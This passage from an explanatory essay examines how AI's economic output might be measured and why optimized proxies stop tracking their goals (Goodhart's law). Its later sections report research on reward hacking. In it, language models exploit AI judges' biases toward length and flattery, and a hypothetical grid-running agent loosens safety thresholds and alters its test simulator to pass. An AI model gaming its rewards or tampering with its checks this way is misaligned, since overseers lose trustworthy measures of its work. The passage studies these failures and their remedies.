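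The gap between the two measures can be far wider. Suppose an office worker spends an hour having an agent build a small app that would have taken 200 hours by hand. The app is worth perhaps two hours of the worker's time, so the worker wouldn't have built it without AI. A time-savings estimate would count 199 hours saved, but the worker is only one hour better off. Cunningham and Whitfill call such projects "Cadillac tasks" and suspect they are common. One of them hadn't built any personal apps until Claude could produce a working one on the first attempt, and he takes this as evidence that the apps weren't worth much to him.

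This problem can affect Anthropic's method, which estimates how long a professional would need to do what Claude did. Claude estimated that the curriculum the teacher got in 11 minutes would have taken 4.5 hours, but without Claude the teacher might have reused last year's. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own estimates of the human effort that AI-assisted code would have required, and treats them as an upper bound on the time saved.

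### Fifty times the tokens

OpenAI's data on its coding agent, Codex, show rapid growth in the volume of AI work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Inside OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many.

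Part of the 13-fold increase in token use by OpenAI's lawyers came from switching from chat to agents, which write many more tokens for each request, so the increase doesn't mean the lawyers did 13 times as much legal work.

Another of the paper's figures looks closer to a measure of output. The share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December to 25.6% in May. But a model estimated those hours from the request, so the figure counts tasks whether or not the agent finished them. The share can also rise just because people use Codex more. If each request had a 1% chance of being for a task that long, 2% of users who sent two requests a month would request at least one such task, and so would 26% of users who sent thirty.

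These figures are good evidence that people find agents worth using and give them bigger jobs than they did a year ago. Estimating economic value from these figures would require knowing what happened to the results.

### What the national statistics show

A country's productivity statistics avoid many of these problems because they are based on what the economy produced, regardless of the tools people used. So far, they show far smaller gains than AI users report. US labour productivity has grown by an average of 1.8% a year since 2019, compared with 2.1% since 1947. In May 2026, Cunningham and Whitfill still described growth in GDP and total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) as modest, while workers reported feeling 2 to 10 times more productive.

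That rules out a general doubling of output per worker, but not the smaller gains in Appel and colleagues' table, which would be hard to spot this early. Economists often average productivity growth over five years to smooth out swings, as Anthropic does in its chart. If AI had raised annual growth by a full percentage point from the start of 2025, the five-year average would be only 0.2 points higher after one year and 0.4 after two. The average alone also couldn't show that AI caused the increase.

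The statistics can also miss real gains. An employee who finishes early and spends the last two hours of the day reading the news has saved time, but the employer still records eight hours of work and the same output. GDP also leaves out most of the value people get from free AI services.

Large gains may take longer to arrive. Johnston and colleagues compare agents to electric motors, whose adoption the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. At first, factories replaced their central steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else where it was. The larger gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged the factory floor around many small motors. The company that He and colleagues studied fits this pattern on a smaller scale. Its output barely changed when the order came, took ten months to double, and rose most among the developers who used AI most heavily.

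The statistics would show modest growth if AI's contribution is small, but also if companies haven't yet reorganized around it. Software should be one of the first industries where we can distinguish these explanations, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. If companies are learning to use the extra code, growth in releases and their users should start to catch up with growth in commits.

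## Can the results be added into one total?

National statistics cover everything an economy produces, so they can't show how much of it came from AI. A direct total would start from the tasks that AI systems complete and put a value on each. The obvious formula combines the measures researchers already use for single tasks:

total = sum over tasks of (human hours replaced × price per hour × success rate × share that is wanted and would not have been done anyway)

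Hours give a big job more weight than a small one, and the price per hour gives skilled work more weight than routine work. The success rate excludes failures. The last term excludes work nobody needed, such as the contract for the cancelled deal, and work that would have been finished without AI.

Suppose a company gives an agent 100 contracts to review. Each would take a person two hours at $60 an hour, the agent succeeds on 80%, and 75% of the reviews are wanted and additional. The total is 200 hours × $60 × 0.8 × 0.75, or $7,200.

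Multiplying the two shares assumes that they are unrelated. If all 20 failures were among the 25 reviews that didn't matter, 75 useful reviews would remain, worth $9,000. If all 20 were among the reviews that did matter, only 55 would remain, worth $6,600. This problem is minor because a company could check which reviews failed, but the other terms have worse problems.

### Hours and dollars disagree

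Two hypothetical AI systems do work that somebody wants, and both always succeed. One completes 1,000 five-minute data-entry tasks, which people are paid $30 an hour to do. The other completes five ten-hour engineering tasks, which people are paid $100 an hour to do.

| | Data entry | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 5 |
| Human hours | 83 | 50 |
| Value at human wages | $2,500 | $5,000 |

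The data-entry system did two thirds more work measured in hours, but the engineering system did twice as much measured in dollars. Better data wouldn't settle which produced more. Counting hours gives an hour of typing the same weight as an hour of engineering. Dollar totals depend on wages, which reflect how scarce a skill is as well as how much good the work does. If engineers' pay halved because AI had learned to do their job, the engineering system's total for the same five designs would drop to $2,500, the same as the data-entry system's.

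Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes "normalized token equivalents", which would put the use of text models, image generators and other AI on one token-based scale without involving hours or wages. Providers already meter use, so the data would be cheap to collect. But somebody would have to decide how many tokens a picture is worth. Like other token counts, the result would only show how heavily an industry uses AI, which is what Brookings wants it for.

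Some output has no natural unit. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, ask what the unit of a song would be, such as its length or complexity. It's also unclear whether an AI-generated song should count as much as one by Taylor Swift. Statisticians often value such works by what they cost to make, but an AI song costs its user almost nothing.

### When a price falls by 90%

Suppose AI cuts the price of a translation from $10 to $1, and a company that used to order 100 a month now orders 300. Its spending on translation falls from $1,000 to $300. At the old price, the 300 translations would be worth $3,000. So the value of its translations either falls by 70% or triples, depending on the price used.

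Statisticians deal with this by valuing both months at the same prices, so only quantities change. Any fixed price shows that output of a single product tripled, but the choice of prices affects a total that covers several products. Suppose the company also buys 100 legal checks a month at $10 each, both before and after the change.

| Valued at | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month's own prices | $2,000 | $1,300 | −35% |
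| Old prices in both months | $2,000 | $4,000 | +100% |
| New prices in both months | $1,100 | $1,300 | +18% |

The second row is a base-price index and the third a current-price index. The base-price index values each of the 200 extra translations at $10, but the company didn't want them at that price. The current-price index values every translation at $1, including the 100 for which the company used to pay $10. Each extra translation was worth between $1 and $10 to the company, but we can't tell the exact value from the prices alone.

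The usual compromise is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the base-price and current-price indices, which here gives a rise of 54%. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses a chained version, which compares each period only with the one before and multiplies the changes together, so the prices are never badly out of date. The compromise hardly matters when prices change by a few per cent a year, because the two indices nearly agree, but for AI they can differ widely.

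### $251 billion or $31 trillion

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) calculates a total for the United States. It treats all AI activity as if it took place on an island that imports electricity and labour from the human economy and sells AI services to it. "AI GDP" is what the island produces minus what it imports.

Since few companies publish what their AI produces, Korinek and McKelvey start from data centres' electricity use. From this they work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply by the chips' hourly rental price. They assume that half the computing goes into developing models and half into running them, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing they use. By this method, AI GDP was $42 billion in 2023 and $251 billion in 2025. Measured in 2023 prices, the 2025 figure is $31.2 trillion, more than the US economy produced in 2023.

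The trillions come from the price index. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance and found that its price per token fell 97% a year. Models' answers to benchmark questions also became 2.2 times as long each year, so they adjusted the annual price decline to 94%. At that rate, a dollar buys about 16 times as much AI each year. Spending on AI services grew about 2.4-fold a year, so real output grew about 39-fold a year.

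Other researchers have measured much slower falls in price. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI services rose 5.9-fold between 2023 and 2025. The table shows the growth in real output that this rise would imply under four price series. The series cover different months, so the last column is only illustrative.

| Price series | Fall per year | Real AI services, 2025 compared with 2023 |
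|---|---|---|
| Each model's own price (Zhu) | 7% | 7 times |
| Posted prices, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 40% | 16 times |
| Posted prices, weighted by tokens and adjusted for quality | 71% | 71 times |
| Cheapest model at each level (Korinek and McKelvey) | 94% | about 1,500 times |

The 40% is from the November version of Zhu's paper and is a little lower than the earlier estimate. The 71% comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which also holds speed and other features fixed.

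The top row misses nearly all the progress because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and an index that follows each model separately doesn't count the improvement. Zhu found that half of the quality-adjusted price fall came in February and September 2025, when important new models entered the data. The bottom row probably overstates the progress, because not every buyer switches to the cheapest adequate model.

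Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) adds that more speed and power may be worth a lot to users only up to some point, so 2,000% more quality-adjusted AI needn't mean 2,000% more value. Korinek and McKelvey also calculate that the quality gains could have added at most 4 percentage points to the country's ordinary GDP in 2025 if they had passed straight into final goods and services.

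### Hours that nobody would have worked

The formula's first and last terms conflict. AI replaces human hours only if a person would otherwise have done the work, but the last term excludes work that would have been done anyway.

Two examples from mathematics show the problem. Both involve formalization, which means rewriting a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A community project led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. According to Anthropic, Claude then did it in 11 days. People were already working on the formalization, so Claude could replace some of their hours, but the work would probably have been done anyway.

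OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is the opposite case. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates how long people would have needed to formalize the proof. It takes an old rule of thumb, 40 hours per page of an undergraduate textbook, and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for the 166-page paper. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. At $100 an hour, the human work would have cost $13 million, but there is no sign that anyone would have paid for it, just as there was none for the app that would have taken 200 hours by hand.

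Taken strictly, the formula gives zero in both cases. The last term is zero for Fermat, and the first is zero for Navier-Stokes because there were no human hours to replace. A repaired formula would have to treat work that people would have done separately from new work. For the first kind, it would count the cost saved or the value of having the result sooner. For new work, it would count what somebody would have paid for it, which is rarely on record. Economists can use surveys to estimate such values, but a log of completed tasks doesn't contain them.

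### A proof with no human equivalent

Some work can't be measured even in hypothetical human hours. Everyone who had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement that bears on how often prime numbers occur, had failed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent programs had checked it.

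Nobody can time a person on a task that no person has completed. Adding up the hours people spent on 167 years of failed attempts to prove the Riemann Hypothesis wouldn't show how long a proof takes. Estimating the hours from the length of the proof is worse. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 800 hours a page, as in the Navier-Stokes estimate, formalizing them would take 200 million hours, or 100,000 people working for a year. At $100 an hour, that is $20 billion. If someone found a 500-page version, the same method would value it at $40 million, although mathematicians would much rather have the short one.

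Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so confirming it wasn't the main reason they wanted a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The proof is so long and rough that no one can say yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Its value could therefore depend on years of human work that has barely started. A total for 2026 would have to include a guess about the results of that work or leave the proof out.

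It is also unclear how much of the proof to credit to AI. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude over months of work. By contrast, most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. A total could count the whole proof as Claude's work, or only what Alpöge could not have done without Claude, which for this problem may be the whole proof.

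### Output that cancels out or does harm

The word "wanted" in the formula creates another difficulty, because the person who orders work isn't always the person it affects. Suppose a gang has an AI write 10,000 personal scam emails, each of which would take someone ten minutes. At $30 an hour, that adds $50,000 to the total, because the gang wanted the emails and they wouldn't have existed otherwise. If banks then use AI to detect the scams, that raises the total further, even if customers end up no safer than before. Spam does less damage, but again only the sender wants it.

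Two companies in a lawsuit can produce the same effect without either doing anything wrong. Each side's AI writes extra briefs that would have taken lawyers 500 hours at $200 an hour, so the total rises by $200,000. If the extra briefs don't change either side's chances of winning, neither company has gained anything, and the judge has more to read. But neither can safely stop alone, because making fewer arguments than the other side might hurt its chances.

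Some of the work in a contest such as a lawsuit is useful. Better arguments may lead to better rulings, and if AI only replaces briefs that lawyers would have written anyway, it does save work. The work that cancels out is whatever each side adds just to keep up with the other. To subtract it from the total, someone would have to know how the case would have ended if both sides had held back.

A single total would have to subtract harmful output, which requires estimating the size of the harm. Brookings wants national statisticians to weigh AI's hidden harms, such as data breaches and lost privacy, against its hidden benefits. It cites research finding that companies with many unfixed security weaknesses earned shareholders about 0.33% less a month than more secure companies. This gives a rough monetary estimate of one kind of harm to companies, but not of the harm to someone who loses their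 savings to a scam.

A total can also fall when things improve. Coyle and Poquiz point out that if a chatbot correctly tells patients which problems need a doctor, the number of recorded medical services may drop while people stay just as healthy. An AI that wrote contracts clear enough to prevent lawsuits would leave fewer legal briefs to count.

### The price of light

Economists have solved a similar problem at least once. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) studied lighting because the service it provides, illumination, is the same whatever the source, so he could compare prices back to Babylon.

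The unit is the lumen-hour, the light that a source of one lumen gives in an hour. Tim Harford describes in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* how Nordhaus burned 9 kg of wood, and later sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light from each with a light meter. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood would have produced 1,000 lumen-hours, as much as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, the same amount of work earned enough to buy 52 years of light from such a bulb.

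Nordhaus found that traditional price indices had understated the growth in the output of light since the early 19th century by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Harford illustrates the difficulty with a journey from Lisbon to Luanda. A historian can follow the price of the sea passage until people start to fly, but must then compare it with the price of a different, faster service. Zhu's finding about new AI models reflects the same problem over months instead of centuries. Nordhaus's result supports economists who suspect that ordinary statistics miss most of the progress in AI.

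Adding the results into one total would require proof that intelligence adds up the way light does. Two lamps give twice as much light as one, and for reading, enough candles can replace a bulb. But two models that each score 130 on Epoch's index don't make a model that scores 260, and a million answers from a weak model may not replace one answer from a strong one. Light can also be measured without knowing what it's for, while nobody can judge a contract without knowing its purpose.

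Some AI services may have good units. For transcription, the unit could be an hour of clear speech with at most 2% of the words wrong, and one could track its price from human typists to the latest model. The same should work for translated pages of a set difficulty. But such price indices would mostly cover routine work, where the result is standard enough to define in advance, and would leave out work like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

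Even a perfect unit doesn't measure value. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) quotes a finding by Jeff Tsao and coworkers at Sandia, a US national laboratory, that as lamps became more efficient, people used so much more light that they saved almost no energy. Some of that light now falls on empty car parks, where a lumen-hour adds as much to the total as one over an operating table.

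### Good enough for a purpose

These objections would also rule out GDP if it had to measure everything useful. GDP leaves out unpaid housework, and it counts what both sides of a lawsuit spend on lawyers. Governments still rely on it because they calculate it by the same rules every year and know roughly what it omits.

The economist Carol Corrado defends such aggregates in *Review of “Making AI Count”* (2025), a reply to Coyle and Poquiz, who had judged that official statistics will capture AI's value poorly. She agrees that the statistics change too slowly, but argues that economists learned a lot about steam, electricity and computers from data on investment and productivity, and sees no reason why the approach should fail for AI. If AI lets an industry produce the same goods with less labour and capital, the industry's total factor productivity will rise, even if no one has counted AI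 tasks. She and her coauthors estimate that making and using software, including AI, accounted for about half of the growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024.

Coyle and Poquiz object that a change in total factor productivity gives little insight into what caused it. That matters more to someone who wants to know how AI improves hospitals than to a central bank that wants to know how fast the economy can grow.

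Choosing a measure is easier when the purpose is narrower. A grid operator needs to know how much electricity data centres use and how fast that is growing, regardless of what the tokens contain. A programme that retrains workers could use Brookings' usage index to see early which industries are taking up AI fastest. Someone studying free services can't rely on sales, since only about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users were paying in 2025, according to Coyle and Poquiz. Korinek and McKelvey's method includes free use because it starts from computing instead of revenue.

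A finance ministry considering a tax on AI services needs to know spending in current dollars. Korinek and McKelvey put this spending at $164 billion for 2025, so a 1% tax would have raised about $1.6 billion if sales had stayed the same. The ministry can make that estimate without deciding whether real output grew 7-fold or 1,500-fold.

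## Why does a measure stop tracking its goal when it is optimized?

A rough figure for AI spending is good enough for planning a tax. But if a company pays people or trains an AI system to raise a figure, that figure must still track the goal after they have looked for every way to raise it. Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

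Goodhart's remark doesn't explain why this happens. There are several reasons, and they matter because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. More than one can affect the same measure.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a company tests a thousand AI agents and buys the one with the top score. Each score is the agent's true quality plus some random error, so the winner is probably both good and lucky. If quality and error are independent, both follow a normal distribution and the error averages zero, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the quality to expect:

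expected quality = average + (score − average) × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

If quality averages 50 points, and quality and measurement error both have a standard deviation of 10, an agent that scores 80 has an expected quality of 65. The company should expect less than the score, but a higher score still means a better agent on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it. The correction prevents disappointment, but when every score has the same error variance, it leaves the ranking unchanged and so doesn't help the company choose a better agent.

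Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes a measure outside the range in which it worked. Suppose a software team can properly review 20 of its agent's code changes a week. Each reviewed change adds one unit of value, and each unreviewed change loses half a unit on average, because some break things. Up to 20 changes, the number of changes equals the value produced. The value then falls to 10 at 40 changes and to zero at 60. The team could not predict this decline from records of weeks with fewer than 20 changes.

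Causal Goodhart happens when a measure is correlated with its goal, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. Busy teams use many tokens and also finish many tasks, so token use predicts output. A manager who orders every team to double its token use will get more tokens but not more finished tasks, because a heavier workload had raised both. This can happen even when nobody cheats and the original data is accurate.

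In adversarial Goodhart, a measure stops tracking its goal because someone else with different aims exploits it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. A supplier that charges for every bug its coding agent fixes has a similar reason to let the agent write buggy code.

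### Work that nobody counts

Even a perfectly accurate count of output can mislead if it covers only part of the job. Suppose a customer support agent can divide ten units of effort between closing complaints, which the company counts, and making sure the customer's problem is solved, which it doesn't count. Call the counted output x and the uncounted care y, and suppose customers' welfare is √(xy), so they need some of both.

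| Counted output (x) | Uncounted care (y) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

As x rises from 2 to 5, the count and welfare rise together, so a company that checked its early results would conclude that it had found a good target. Beyond 5, every increase in the count makes customers worse off. The last step raises the count by only 25% and removes all the remaining welfare.

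Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding the count would lead an employee to do this. They start with a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to teach the basic skills on the tests instead.

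In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker will put in a certain amount of effort without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between tasks. An employer who pays a fixed wage can therefore ask for a sensible split. But if the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, the worker earns most by putting all their effort into it. So if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, even though the completion date is easy to check. A homeowner can't easily measure attention to detail, and a builder in a hurry would neglect it.

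The result is this extreme because the model assumes that effort on one task comes entirely at the expense of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also have a more general formula. If the count is exact and the worker still does some of both tasks, it reduces to:

best bonus = value of one more counted unit − value of the uncounted work it displaces

Suppose closing one more complaint is worth $10 and displaces $6 worth of care. The best bonus is $4. If it displaces $12 worth of care, the formula gives −$2, but workers can usually avoid a penalty by closing fewer complaints or not reporting them, so the company should pay no bonus. Closing complaints and providing care can also help each other. If reading the customer's history speeds up closing the complaint and improves the care, one more closed complaint might add $3 worth of care, and the best bonus would be $13. Whether a company should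 reward a count therefore depends on how much the counted work displaces or improves the uncounted work.

AI agents also have limited tokens and time to divide between tasks. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports that Wang and Huang extended the economists' result to AI. They proved that when an agent optimizes an evaluation that covers only some dimensions of quality, it must put too little into the others.

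### An incomplete goal, pursued to the end

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that the harm from an incomplete goal can be unlimited. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot gets a proxy that mentions only some of them. The person eventually ends up below any level of utility one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes, under these assumptions:

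- More of any attribute is better, but it uses up limited resources.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The proxy never changes, and the robot raises it as far as possible.

The proof relies on the robot always being able to raise the proxy a little more by taking resources from an attribute the proxy omits. At first the trade may be worthwhile. But if each extra bit of an attribute the proxy includes is worth less than the last, the person eventually loses more from the trade than they gain.

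Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy is the sum of only the first two. Total value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system optimizes the proxy, the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14 when revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 each and the other two drop to 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.

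The loss is small here because I have let no attribute fall below zero.

 

In the theorem, the loss becomes unlimited only if an omitted attribute can keep falling without limit. That condition may not hold for many jobs, because an attribute such as care for a customer can't fall below zero, though a complete lack of care can still do serious harm. The theorem also doesn't specify how soon the harm arrives.

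A proxy can go wrong even if it leaves nothing out. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), this can happen when a useful step is rewarded even slightly as if it were a goal in itself. Suppose a coding agent earns 100 points for each product it finishes, and each product takes 50 days. Because tests help, its designers add 5 points for each day spent writing tests. The agent now earns more by writing tests forever, at 5 points a day, than by finishing products, at an average of 2.

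### Reward that rises and then falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. Studying this with real people would have required a huge number of judgments, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized language models to score well with the smaller ones while tracking the gold model's score.

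They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. The gold score followed a simple curve in each case:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5.

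Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization but didn't over-optimize more.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random, regressional error can't explain the fall, because under the earlier formula expected quality always rises with the score.

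These experiments used older GPT-3 models, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in newer methods that don't use a separate reward model. Correcting for response length didn't eliminate the problem.

Developers now also train models on rubrics, which are checklists that an AI judge uses to score open-ended work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that similar checklists are used as benchmarks for law, finance and consulting. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score being optimized kept rising to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

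Sometimes optimizing a proxy doesn't improve the true goal even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained legal reasoning models on a proxy that rewarded surface features of their answers. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero throughout.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The biases include preferences for long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be correct. Noise averages out over many answers, but a model can learn to exploit a bias every time.

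### When rare errors dominate

When a proxy is heavily optimized, the size of its typical error matters less than the size of its rarest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as true value plus error and analyzes what happens when the error is heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a normal one. Formally, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

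Suppose an agent makes 100,000 attempts at a task, each with a true value between 0 and 10, and keeps the one with the highest score. If scoring errors never exceed one point and the best attempt is worth about 10, the winner is worth at least about 8. Now suppose one attempt in a thousand triggers a scoring glitch that adds anything from 100 to 10,000 points. About a hundred attempts will be affected, and the one with the biggest glitch will win. Its expected true value is about average, so picking the highest score is little better than picking an attempt at random.

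Kwa and colleagues prove that if a measure's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of whatever passes falls back to the average before selection.

Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, but this can also fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are extremely large. Suppose a model behaves as before 99,999 times out of 100,000, and once writes something that the reward model mistakenly scores at a million points. Its average score rises by about ten, but the penalty is tiny because its behaviour has barely changed.

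The proof shows what can happen, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of it in practice. Scores from the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. When they optimized text for a high score, the score rose only a little, and the original model was extremely unlikely to write that text.

Measures of AI output could be more vulnerable. Estimates of the human hours an AI has replaced look heavy-tailed, since the page-count method gave 200 million hours for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An AI system rewarded for hours replaced would do best to look for another task with an absurdly high estimate, whether or not anyone wanted the result.

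A proxy with light-tailed error can still fail if the error is related to the true value. Suppose a judge scores excellent and terrible work exactly but is erratic about mediocre work. The highest scores will go to mediocre work that the judge happened to overrate. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a link between error and value explains why Gao's gold scores fell.

### When a proxy is still worth optimizing

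A company that refuses to use any imperfect target may also do badly. In the support example, a company without a target stays at 2 units of output and 8 of care, where welfare is 4. If it rewards the count and stops before output reaches 8 and care falls to 2, its customers are better off.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four possible results of pushing a proxy towards its maximum.

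| Result | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, though the proxy stops being informative |
| Weak | Stays below some limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum |

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the options with the very highest scores are all very good, but there is almost no correlation between their scores and their true value. Someone who saw only that the correlation had vanished might wrongly abandon a useful measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scorers, options with higher scores tend to have lower true value.

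*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's accuracy among the best answers determines how well training works. A judge that reliably tells bad contracts from decent ones, but not decent ones from excellent ones, could have high average accuracy and still be a poor target for an agent that already writes decent contracts.

How hard a measure is optimized also matters, and a more capable agent can optimize it harder. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the best plan for a fixed goal about outcomes. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this agent will do worse than one that acts at random, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and has the goal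 of reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also has to pass simulated tests, so it changes the simulator. An incompetent agent would be safer, because it couldn't get such changes to work.

The main proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. That is unrealistic, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes and argue that allowing for these similarities is unlikely to solve the problem, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work.

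They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about people's preferences is enough for some proxy to do better than no optimization, provided the optimization pressure is weak enough. This guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the metric a company chooses is suitable.

### Remedies that follow from the theory

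The obvious remedy is to stop optimizing early. In the support example, the company should stop at 5 and 5, but it can't tell from the count alone when it has reached that point. It needs a separate check on the goal, such as calling a few customers each week. A check can be too slow and expensive to use for every task and still be good enough to show when to stop, as long as nobody is rewarded for raising its result.

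Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point is less of an improvement than it sounds. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the effect on the gold score was much like that of stopping early. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how far a developer should go. The achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

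M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimization adds nothing and may do harm. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises the square root of log M by only 40%. The experiments used a large reward model in place of people, so the rule still needs testing on human preferences.

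Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests rewarding the count less, or not at all, as when an employer pays a fixed wage. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to count its output without using the count in training.

The company can also set a minimum for the neglected work. If it requires at least 5 units of care, an agent that maximizes the count will choose 5 and 5, which is the best split. The minimum doesn't have to be exactly right, since anything from 3 to 7 gives a welfare of at least 4.6, compared with zero when there is no minimum. But the company has to be able to check the care, at least roughly, or the agent will only appear to provide it.

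Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter constraint, in which the robot must leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the rule blocks worthwhile trades. A robot that starts with 8 units of care and may not reduce them can never reach 5 units of care and 5 of the measured attribute. Such a rule is also hard to write for attributes that nobody has thought to list.

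An employer can also divide the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another worker the rest, with weak rewards. A software company could reward one agent for the number of working changes it writes and have a separate reviewer whose reward doesn't depend on that number. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and someone writing a contract quickly, for example, can't leave all the care to another person.

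A developer can cap the reward so that one extreme error can't outweigh everything else, for example by crediting no task with more than 40 human hours. But sometimes the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

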